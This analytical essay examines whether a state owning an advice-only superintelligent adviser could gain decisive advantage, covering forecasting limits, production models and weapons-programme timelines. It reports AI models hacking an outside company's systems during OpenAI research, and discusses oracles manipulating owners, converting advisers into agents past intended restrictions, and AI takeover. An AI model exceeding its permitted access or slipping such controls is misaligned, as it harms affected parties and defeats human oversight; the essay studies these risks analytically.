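AI companies publish figures on how much their systems contribute to building new ones, but outsiders can check few of these figures. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold, but Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

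Such polls warrant caution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the treatment of AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, so doubts about the survey are no reason to assume that the effect is small.

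In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The figure was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint. More than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic derived the index from Slack messages and other internal records of who did the work, so it doesn't measure how much faster the work went.

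OpenAI is also trying to automate research. In an early September 2026 update on that work, it said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). Testing and containing agents can therefore delay even an experienced company.

These systems are far weaker than the adviser, but the state might be able to combine the two. Anthropic finds that Claude is already good at running experiments towards a goal set by someone else, but much worse at choosing the goals. A superintelligent adviser would presumably be excellent at choosing them. If the state let ordinary agents act on the adviser's research plans, it might need few engineers to build a better agent. But using agents this way would already break the advice-only condition, before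 the new agent existed.

### A system designed not to act

Some researchers hope to build very capable systems that never become agents. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain what it has observed, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Developers would train it to explain the world, without giving it goals of its own or rewarding it for pleasing people. Bengio and his colleagues suggested using it to speed up scientific research and to safeguard other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. They also saw it as a way to study how to build more advanced AI safely.

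A successful Scientist AI would reduce the danger that an oracle manipulates its owner, but the owner could still want an agent. An engineer could ask it how likely each of a thousand possible actions was to achieve some aim, then write a short program that carries out the most promising one and repeats the query. One of the suggested uses of Scientist AI is helping people design safe agents, and a system that can do this would probably also know a great deal about designing effective ones. Its builders could restrict who may question it and which programs may use its answers. Those restrictions might well stop a thief or a careless employee, but a state that owns the system can lift them.

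### With and without conversion

If the state is free to convert its adviser into an agent, its prospects depend on whether it has enough hardware, time and confidence to finish before its rivals respond. Connecting the adviser to tools looks feasible within two years, if the cabinet dares. Training a new system in that time looks much harder, and a state without spare computing power might not finish. Even after a successful conversion, the state would have one per cent of world output and an ordinary army, so it would still have to use fast research, trading or hacking to gain an advantage that no coalition could reverse. Rivals who learned of the adviser might also expect a conversion and act before it was complete.

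Conversion might be ruled out for several reasons. The cabinet may fear losing control of the agent, officials may refuse to build a machine that would let their leaders do without them, or a treaty with inspections might forbid it. Any of these barriers could fail, since a government that has kept to advice for a year could change its mind within a week if a war were going badly. But as long as conversion is ruled out, the state can act only through people. Whether superhuman advice alone can give it a decisive strategic advantage then depends on how good the advice can be and how much the state's people can do with it.

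## Chaos, feedback and adapting opponents as limits on foresight

Without conversion, the state can gain only as much as its adviser's answers are worth, and many strategic answers are partly forecasts. A cabinet that asks whether to blockade a neighbour wants to know how the neighbour, its allies and the markets will respond. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore see the future as plainly as the past. No adviser can come close to that. Small errors about the present can grow until they ruin a forecast, people can react to a forecast in ways that make it false, and an opponent can deliberately act at random. Greater intelligence helps by a different amount in each case.

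### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. In the simplest case an initial error e₀ becomes e₀ × exp(λt) after a time t, where λ is the rate of growth. If a forecast's user can tolerate an error of size a, the forecast stays useful until the time

T = (1/λ) ln(a / e₀).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it slowly. Measuring the present a thousand times as precisely adds ln(1000)/λ to the horizon, which is about ten doubling times of the error, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If errors double every two days, that adds about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement adds about 40. An adviser can correct faults in the forecasting model, but its reasoning can't replace measurements that nobody has taken.

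The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the effect in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while and then diverged. Lorenz later argued that the real atmosphere may be even less predictable than the formula implies. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each further gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the horizon stays finite however good the instruments are.

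Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, applied this to AI by assuming a mind with unlimited computing power that still has to obey physics, so the limits they describe hold for any adviser. They report that after about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from local climate records. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), chaos makes weather forecasts random at about 15 days. If both figures are right, a perfect forecaster could forecast the weather only about five days further ahead than today's models.

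Pinball has an even shorter prediction horizon. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to such arguments, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the prediction by about four collisions. An initial error the width of an atom grows to more than a centimetre within twelve collisions, and quantum mechanics makes it impossible to eliminate such errors entirely.

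It is much less clear how far chaos limits forecasts about people. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but leave open whether the brain as a whole mostly does. If it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to control someone precisely over a long period. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this point to stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that the AI had planned. Such chains look implausible, but much human behaviour is easy to predict, such as whether most soldiers will turn up for duty tomorrow. Nobody has measured λ for a cabinet or an alliance, so the formula is only an analogy in politics.

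The statistics of events may be predictable even when single events are not. Nobody can forecast rain for a particular day next June, but farmers know roughly how wet June will be. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves shift unpredictably. International politics may well be such a system, since the frequency of wars in one century is a poor predictor of their frequency in the next.

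The best reply to the argument from chaos is that an actor needs little long-range prediction if it can correct course often. A driver needs to see the next bend but doesn't need to know where the steering wheel will be in an hour. T therefore has to exceed only the time between corrections, not the length of the whole plan. Suppose one of the state's plans can tolerate errors up to 32 times as large as those in its latest reports. If errors double every day, they reach that limit in five days, so a correction every four days keeps the plan on course. But if the staff need a week to collect reports, question the adviser and send out new orders, the plan fails even though the adviser's answers were all excellent.

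Correction also takes strength. The state might notice a hostile coalition forming in good time and have nothing to offer its members.

An actor can also stay away from the unpredictable parts of a problem. *You can't predict a game of pinball* observes that players who want to do better often try to avoid the chaotic interactions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader said that the owner of a well-behaved oracle would ask it for plans, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and that the oracle would offer plans that didn't depend on such predictions. That seems right, so chaos removes some of the state's options without making the adviser useless. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the stronger claim that chaos would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over, but a machine that acts for itself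 can correct its course far more often than a cabinet can.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a storm, voters and depositors may change their behaviour when they hear a forecast about themselves, a property called reflexivity. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections from the same year, argued that a correct public forecast is often possible, although some social scientists thought reflexivity ruled out reliable public forecasts of social events. The forecaster has to allow for the reaction and publish a figure that will still be true after people have read it, which mathematicians call a fixed point. If F(p) is the outcome when the forecaster publishes p, the forecast comes true when F(p) = p. A fixed point must exist if p and F(p) lie in the same closed range, such as 0 to 100 per cent, and F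 has no jumps.

Suppose a candidate would win 56 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast above 50. Each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers the candidate's share by half a point, because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of p therefore leads to a share of F(p) = 56 − 0.5(p − 50). If a pollster publishes 56, the candidate will get 53, but a published forecast of 54 will be right, because F(54) = 54.

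Sometimes any of several forecasts could come true, because people react to the forecast itself. For example, 5 per cent of a bank's depositors might withdraw their money after reading that few people will, while 90 per cent might withdraw after reading any forecast above 20 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent would then both be correct, so a forecaster whom everyone trusts decides whether the bank survives by choosing which to publish. The state could try to use this against a rival's banks, though depositors may not believe a hostile government.

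In other cases no simple forecast works. Suppose a bank will fail unless its government rescues it, and the government will do so only if a trusted forecaster predicts failure. Predicting failure triggers the rescue and predicting survival lets the bank fail, so both forecasts are wrong. The fixed-point argument no longer applies because the government's response is discontinuous. If the chance of a rescue instead equals the announced probability of failure, a forecast of 50 per cent is right, though it is of little use to a depositor.

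Later work also found that correct public predictions are possible but can be difficult to make. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction. They studied forecasters who publish a prediction, observe how people respond, fit a new prediction to the results and publish again. The forecasts converge if people respond weakly enough. The pollster in the election example would publish 56, then 53, 54.5 and 53.75, approaching 54. If each point in the forecast moved the vote by one and a half points instead of half a point, the same procedure would give 56, 47 and 60.5, with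 the errors growing each time.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives a more optimistic result: an efficient method can always predict social events accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data. Its standard of accuracy is outcome indistinguishability, which predictions meet if they pass a chosen set of statistical comparisons with what happened. The forecast of 50 per cent for the doomed bank shows why such accuracy may be of little use to someone making a decision.

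The adviser in the example has an advantage over a pollster because its forecasts can stay private. If it tells only the cabinet that the candidate will get 56 per cent, voters can't react to the forecast. But the cabinet's own actions can still change the outcome. If the treasury pulls its money out of a foreign bank, other depositors may notice and follow, so the adviser has to predict what will happen after the state acts on its advice. Good advice can also make its own forecast false. Suppose the adviser warns of an attack in June, the state mobilises in response, and no attack comes. Ministers can't tell whether the warning prevented the attack or was mistaken.

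### Opponents who randomise

A rival government is trying to defeat the state, whereas voters who react to a poll are not usually trying to defeat the pollster. The simplest model of this contest is matching pennies, in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the rival wins if they differ.

If the rival tosses a fair coin, even a superintelligent predictor wins only half the time, because there is no pattern to find. If the predictor chooses heads with probability q, its chance of winning is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for every q.

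People who try to invent a random sequence of coin flips usually switch between heads and tails too often. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs built simple machines that exploited such habits to beat people at a game of predicting their next choice. If a rival chooses heads 60 per cent of the time, a predictor who always says heads wins 60 per cent of rounds and has about a 97 per cent chance of being ahead after a hundred. The same bias helps far less in a war decided by a single choice, because the predictor still has a 40 per cent chance of losing.

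Governments have further reasons not to randomise. A general who chose a landing beach at random would have trouble justifying a defeat to parliament. Some options also require more resources than others, and troops start moving weeks before the attack, so the enemy can observe the preparations even if the choice was random. Even so, a rival that feared a superhuman predictor could partly protect itself by flipping a coin, which takes fewer resources than almost any other countermeasure.

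Randomising removes only the advantage that comes from guessing the rival's choice. Most conflicts are not symmetric games with even odds. Suppose the state can attack one of two ports and its rival can guard only one. An attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time at an unguarded port and 40 per cent at a guarded one. If the rival picks at random, the state wins 60 per cent of the time, whereas perfect prediction would have raised that to 80. Now suppose the adviser designs better landing craft, which raise the success rates to 95 per cent at an unguarded port and 85 per cent at a guarded one. The state then wins 90 per cent of the time even if the rival randomises perfectly. In this example, the better craft add 30 percentage points to the state's chance of winning, compared with 20 for perfect prediction.

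### The forecasting record

These models don't show how far ahead people can forecast in practice. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared about two decades of forecasts by several hundred political and economic experts with what happened. On average the experts failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, and they often did worse. He later wrote that their accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years ahead. Tetlock and his colleagues then ran tournaments that identified "superforecasters", people whose records were consistently much better than other entrants'. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015, as Hindustan Times reports, that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, a gain of about eight months.

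Specialist knowledge may improve forecasts less than one would expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 2022 forecasts by superforecasters with those by experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall.

AI systems improved quickly between 2025 and 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots answers the same questions as ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

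| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions, all due to resolve within months. Typical tournament questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice ones (−5.02), but Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

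The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices and conflict records. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about single events. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. On the index used, coin-flip guesses score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from the firm Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

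Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. They had also answered their questions only once, in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer ones. The institute acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

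Good Judgment also objected that some systems may copy the market prices they see. In an earlier test, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated with those prices at 0.994. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked every ForecastBench entrant with enough resolved market questions and found none that beat the price it was given, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't either. A forecast that only matches the market may be accurate, but it gives a state no advantage over rivals who can see the same prices online.

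In September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. An AI from the firm Preseen had come third in the spring cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen. Questions in the summer cup included the price of crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches. Still, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, gives a reason to prefer these results to many published claims. It warns against relying on tests that use already resolved questions, because information about the answers can leak into the system.

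The best machines forecast about as well as the best humans. This may be because both are close to the limit of what anyone can know a few months ahead, or because the machines are passing the human level on their way up. A single year of rapid improvement can't show which. If AI scores level off just above the superforecasters' while the systems keep improving at other tasks, that would be good evidence of a low limit on forecasting accuracy. A superintelligent adviser would then forecast elections and oil prices only slightly better than systems anyone can rent.

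None of these contests closely matches the forecasts the state most needs. The cup covers four months, while the state's lead lasts two years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a crash. Almost all of a cabinet's questions are conditional, since it wants to know what will happen if it takes a particular step. It also needs to know what the step would cause, and no study has measured how well AI systems predict that. The institute's researchers plan to use Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

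The same essay describes how good forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year, perhaps because they usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. There is no such history for a world in which one state has a superintelligence. The adviser might reason well without it, but the forecasting record gives no evidence either way.

### Which advice needs foresight

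Long-range foresight matters most for plans that commit the state early to events it can't control, such as an alliance that will pay off only if a friendly party wins an election in eighteen months, or a large bet on the price of oil in two years. The outcome of a chain of provocations meant to split a hostile coalition is even harder to predict, because each government's reaction depends on the previous one and the targets may realise what the state is doing. For such plans the adviser can offer better probabilities and more fallback positions, but probably nothing close to certainty.

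Shorter plans are less exposed to these limits on foresight. In a negotiation, the adviser needs to anticipate the next reply and can revise its view when that reply comes. Supply officers can reroute trains every morning. In these cases, the adviser's usefulness depends less on the limits of prediction than on how fast the staff can report to it and carry out its corrections.

Engineering design needs little of this kind of foresight. Steel doesn't change its strength in response to a published forecast, or randomise its behaviour to avoid being predicted. The turbulent water around a submarine is chaotic, but this poses no great difficulty because the designer needs only the average drag and noise, not the path of each eddy. Engineers can also test a prototype and correct it before anything depends on it. The same is true of a vaccine, a cipher or a cheaper way to make explosives, although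 biology will make the vaccine slower to test.

The state still needs foresight when it decides which design to build. A submarine that takes eighteen months to finish may face an enemy that has spent those months improving its sonar. The adviser can reduce this risk by choosing a weapon that would work against every countermeasure the rival could field within the two years. To find one, the adviser has to work out what physics and industrial capacity would allow the rival to build, which is easier than predicting what the rival's ministers will decide.

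## Models of plans carried out by people

Once the cabinet has chosen a weapon, people have to build it. A superhuman adviser can help with that too, by redesigning the factory, planning each worker's day and catching mistakes before they cause a month's delay. Such help could raise the state's output without much shortening the time it takes to build something new. For example, a shipyard that launches ten times as many submarines a year may still need eighteen months to build each one.

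### Tenfold output from the same people

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a "rough research note" published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tried to estimate how much AI could raise physical production before robots take over the work. They expect production to grow in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and eventually microscopic machines do the building. An owner whose AI can only give advice would stay in the first stage.

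In that stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so the AI could watch and advise each of them as they work. The AI would also improve how whole factories run and coordinate large projects, changing the plan as conditions changed. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains.

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | Within a firm, the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
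| Better-run organisations | About 3× | Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | About 2× | An assumption that many office workers move to physical work |
| Total | About 10× | The product, 12, rounded down |

They give no date for reaching the total, but they think the change could in principle come quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

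The estimate for workers is based partly on a study of mostly manual jobs in which the standard deviation of performance was a fifth of the average. If performance is normally distributed, a worker three standard deviations above the average, about one in 740, produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study gives 1.9 times.

The policy researcher David Manheim objected that the assumption of a normal distribution predetermines the answer. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, raising everyone to their level would yield far more than a doubling. He added that most studies measure kinds of work in which nobody can be far above average. Benjamin Todd, who has written about how much people differ in productivity, replied that studies usually find a normal distribution even when they measure output objectively. He said that distributions are clearly skewed only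 in relatively elite knowledge work, though studies may miss some effects, such as a good worker's influence on team morale.

Todd's reply seems right for manual work, where a moderately skewed distribution would change little. A lognormal distribution with the same average and standard deviation has a longer upper tail, but it raises the two figures only from 1.6 to about 1.8 and from 1.9 to about 2.3. It is less clear that instruction can turn average workers into the best ones, because some of the difference comes from strength, dexterity and wanting to do the job well, which instructions through an earpiece can't supply.

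The other two factors also have problems. The best firms often have the best workers, so multiplying the gains may count some of the gains twice. These firms also tend to have better machines, which Davidson and Hadshar allowed for by using two standard deviations for firms instead of three. The last factor depends on the country. As one reader pointed out, manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so moving knowledge workers into manual jobs could not double the manual workforce everywhere. It might in a rich country, but the advised state also needs many of its office staff to question the adviser and pass on its answers.

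Extra workers also need machines. In a common economic formula, output is proportional to K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is the stock of buildings and equipment and L is the effective amount of labour. If L rises twelvefold and K stays the same, output rises only about 5.7-fold. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar allowance elsewhere in the note when they estimate how fast factories could build more factories. They call a sixfold gain from better workers and management aggressive and use a twofold to fourfold gain instead.

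American shipyards in the Second World War show that organisation can achieve a great deal with inexperienced workers. The first Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, took more than 200 days each to build. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, because the yards had standardised the work and assembled large sections before joining them. The economist Peter Thompson later found that much of the productivity gain others had attributed to learning came from new investment. The yards were also building the same simple ship repeatedly, and the state's workers would have less chance to practise on a new weapon.

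Live cameras are also hard to reconcile with the advice-only condition, under which the adviser has no network connection. A strict cabinet could have staff load each day's recordings in the evening and hand out new instructions in the morning. This would keep most of the gain from better schedules and factory layouts, but the adviser could not correct a welder mid-weld. A closed network between the cameras and the adviser could allow such corrections, but the adviser would then be giving thousands of people orders that no official had read.

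The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma gives a much lower estimate. His *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. In the average Tool World simulation, AI added 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which would make an economy about 4 per cent larger after twenty years than it would otherwise be. The Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than the Tool World on average.

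Those tools are narrow systems, however, and Sytsma's model assumes that the human population limits growth in the Tool World, so it can't show how much a superintelligence could raise the output of a fixed number of people. Davidson and Hadshar's note addresses that question more directly, but with much weaker methods. A threefold to sixfold gain in the first two years looks more defensible than a tenfold gain, since new equipment and new habits take time.

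Even the full tenfold gain would leave the state with 10 units of output, against 99 for the rest of the world. It could still spend more on arms. If it spent 40 per cent of its output on them, as countries have done in major wars, it would spend 4 units, while the rest of the world would spend about 2.5 if it kept to roughly the present average of 2.5 per cent. But its rivals could overtake it by raising their share to 5 per cent, and they already have large arsenals. With a 5.7-fold gain, even 40 per cent of the state's output would be less than the rest of the world spends on arms now.

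### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl observed in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation can save no more time than that part took. If a part that takes a share p of the total time becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical weapons programme that takes ten years, with four years of thinking and six of building and testing, so that p is 0.4. An adviser that makes the thinking ten times as fast cuts the programme to 6.4 years, and one that thinks instantly cuts it to six years, about five months less.

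To save more, the state has to shorten the building and testing as well. Halving them leaves three years.

| How much faster people build and test | Total with instant thinking | Total with thinking at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 6 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 times | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 times | 3 years | 7 years |
| 3 times | 2 years | 6 years |

To fit the programme into the state's two-year lead, people would have to build and test three times as fast, and even then the weapon would be ready only on the day the lead ended. If the adviser can at most halve the time physical work takes, the state should choose projects whose physical work would ordinarily take well under four years.

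Extra output doesn't necessarily speed up a single project. Ten times as many workers can build ten hulls at once, but they can't all fit inside one, and concrete sets no faster in a larger economy.

Good advice could still halve the physical work by preventing failures. If the six years consist of four eighteen-month rounds of building and testing, a better design that needs only two rounds would take three years. A calculation that only speeds up the thinking would leave out this saving, because it comes from the quality of the thinking.

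Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts follow one another and that the task stays the same. If engineers already design the later parts of a weapon while builders work on the earlier ones, instant design saves less time than the table shows. But an adviser might find a different weapon that needs much less building. During the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers made a bomb for deep bunkers using surplus artillery barrels as casings, and aircraft dropped the first ones within about a month. Attacks on computer networks need no factory. The limit in the ten-year example therefore applies only to a given project, and the adviser's choice of project may matter more than any speed-up.

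### Where real programmes spent their time

The dates of historical programmes give a rough check, although the programmes don't divide neatly into thinking and building. This table divides three programmes at the point where large-scale construction or flight testing began.

| Programme | Before that point | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb: discovery of fission, December 1938; ground broken at Oak Ridge, February 1943; first explosion, July 1945 | 50 months | 29 months |
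| Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile: top priority in the Air Force, May 1954; first flight, June 1957; in service, September 1959 | 37 months | 27 months |
| F-35 fighter: contract, October 2001; first flight, December 2006; in service with the US Marines, July 2015 | 62 months | 103 months |

In all three cases, the later period alone lasted longer than the state's lead. Even if an adviser had cut everything before the dividing point to a single day, it would still have needed to shorten the later period.

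The atomic bomb is the most favourable case for an adviser. Much of the time before 1943 went on research, argument and official hesitation, and good advice might have prevented nearly all of that delay. The Manhattan Project then pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work best. An adviser might have picked one and saved a great deal of labour. But the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than 80 per cent of the project's money, while the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent. By May 1945 the uranium bomb lacked only its uranium, which the plants were still producing.

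Design problems delayed the plutonium bomb more. In 1944, measurements of reactor-made plutonium showed that the simplest design would not work, and Los Alamos had to reorganise around a harder one. An adviser might have suspected the problem earlier, but people still had to run a reactor to make the plutonium before anyone could measure it.

Better foresight might have saved more time on the other two programmes. The first two Atlas test flights failed, and the third succeeded in December 1957. In 2004 the F-35's designers found that the version for short take-offs was about a tonne too heavy, and the redesign delayed the programme by more than a year. A superhuman engineer would probably have avoided that mistake. The F-35 later needed a lot of software work, which is mostly thinking, so an adviser could have shortened that work considerably. But pilots also had to fly thousands of test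 flights, and nobody could reasonably have skipped them all based on a prediction.

AI has already shortened the thinking part of drug development much more than the physical part. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find and design drugs, reported taking about 18 months to find a target for a lung disease and a candidate drug to act on it. The first person received the drug in November 2021. The results of a twelve-week trial in 71 patients appeared 43 months later, in June 2025, and larger trials still lay ahead.

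Better design could also save time if fewer drugs failed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. Only 4 of 10 had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and this is about average. The samples are small, and a superintelligence might predict much better what a drug does in a sick person. A state that skipped the trials would discover side effects only after it had started using the drugs.

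### Skills that nobody wrote down

These timelines assume that workers can carry out a good design once they have it. Often they can't, because part of the skill is tacit knowledge, things people know how to do but haven't put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one.

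In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the same argument about bombs. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said that newcomers needed years of work beside experienced colleagues to learn the craft. Other countries' programmes give the argument some support. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet Union needed about four years after the war to test a copy. Britain took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding in 1947 to build one, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

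Both countries also had to obtain uranium and build plants, which weakens this evidence. There is also contrary evidence from the 1960s, when the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Reviewers judged that their design would probably have worked. A lack of tacit knowledge may therefore hinder design less than manufacture, for which the state depends on its own people.

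*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) compares state programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq, with terrorist efforts, including that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Money, trained scientists and documents were often not enough for a programme to succeed. Programmes did better when teams stayed together, managers coordinated their work and people could speak freely about what had gone wrong. Secrecy made this harder because it separated people who needed to learn from one another. The advised state has the same difficulty, since it must hide its adviser while its workers learn to use the advice.

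Detailed instruction in real time might replace some of this knowledge. How much depends on why nobody has written it down.

Experts sometimes left out steps they could have explained, either because they didn't think to mention them or because they chose not to share them. An adviser could fill many of these gaps from general knowledge and ask for a photograph whenever something looked wrong. A worker who can consult a patient expert all day is in a much better position than Collins's scientists were with a journal article. Researchers have begun to test AI instruction on novices in a biology laboratory, though with systems far weaker than the adviser.

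Other skills are physical and have to be practised. A welder can hear that the arc is too long and correct it before anyone could tell them to. An adviser can shorten the training by pointing out each fault, but the welder still has to practise. The adviser could also avoid the need for such skills by choosing parts that unskilled people can bolt together or machines that need little skill to run. The shipyards of the 1940s did much the same when they divided the work into simple tasks.

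Teams also develop shared habits by working together, such as who warns whom when an instrument reading drifts. An adviser could write better procedures for a new team, but its members would still have to learn to rely on each other. If they are frightened, they may hide their mistakes from the cameras.

The hardest case is knowledge that even the experts lack. Around 2000, American engineers tried to resume production of Fogbank, a warhead material that had been out of production for about a decade. They followed the old process, but the product was not good enough. After years of work they discovered that the original had depended on an impurity. Its makers had never recognised the impurity's importance, so questioning them would not have revealed it. A superintelligence might have suspected the impurity much sooner, but people would still have had to run the tests to confirm it.

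The adviser could probably remove much of the delay caused by poor explanation, but less of the delay caused by the need for practice. We can't estimate either amount from existing evidence, because every historical programme relied on documents and human teachers. Since people would still need practice, the state has reason to choose weapons close to what its factories already make.

### When an economic lead feeds on itself

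A state that gains threefold or tenfold in its first two years might use that gain to make further gains. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models when this would happen, using two economies, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, how widely it uses AI in production, and the hardware available to run it. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. Sytsma calls the advantage decisive if the gaps keep widening on their own, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time.

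The gaps in quality, use and hardware tend to shrink, at rates a, b and c respectively, because rivals copy and invest. Three feedbacks work against this and can make an early lead self-reinforcing. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it (with strength β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

- Better AI speeds up the development of still better AI by more than rivals can copy, which makes a negative.
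- Hardware is plentiful, and use and learning reinforce each other faster than the gaps close: βρ > ab.
- Hardware is scarce, but the leader's income buys more of it quickly enough: βμ > a(c − μ).

One of Sytsma's illustrations sets a, b and c at 0.15 a year, so each gap would halve in about four and a half years if nothing else affected it. The feedbacks are β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. The lead grows if hardware is plentiful, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225, but shrinks if hardware is scarce, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. A chip shortage alone can therefore make a lasting lead temporary.

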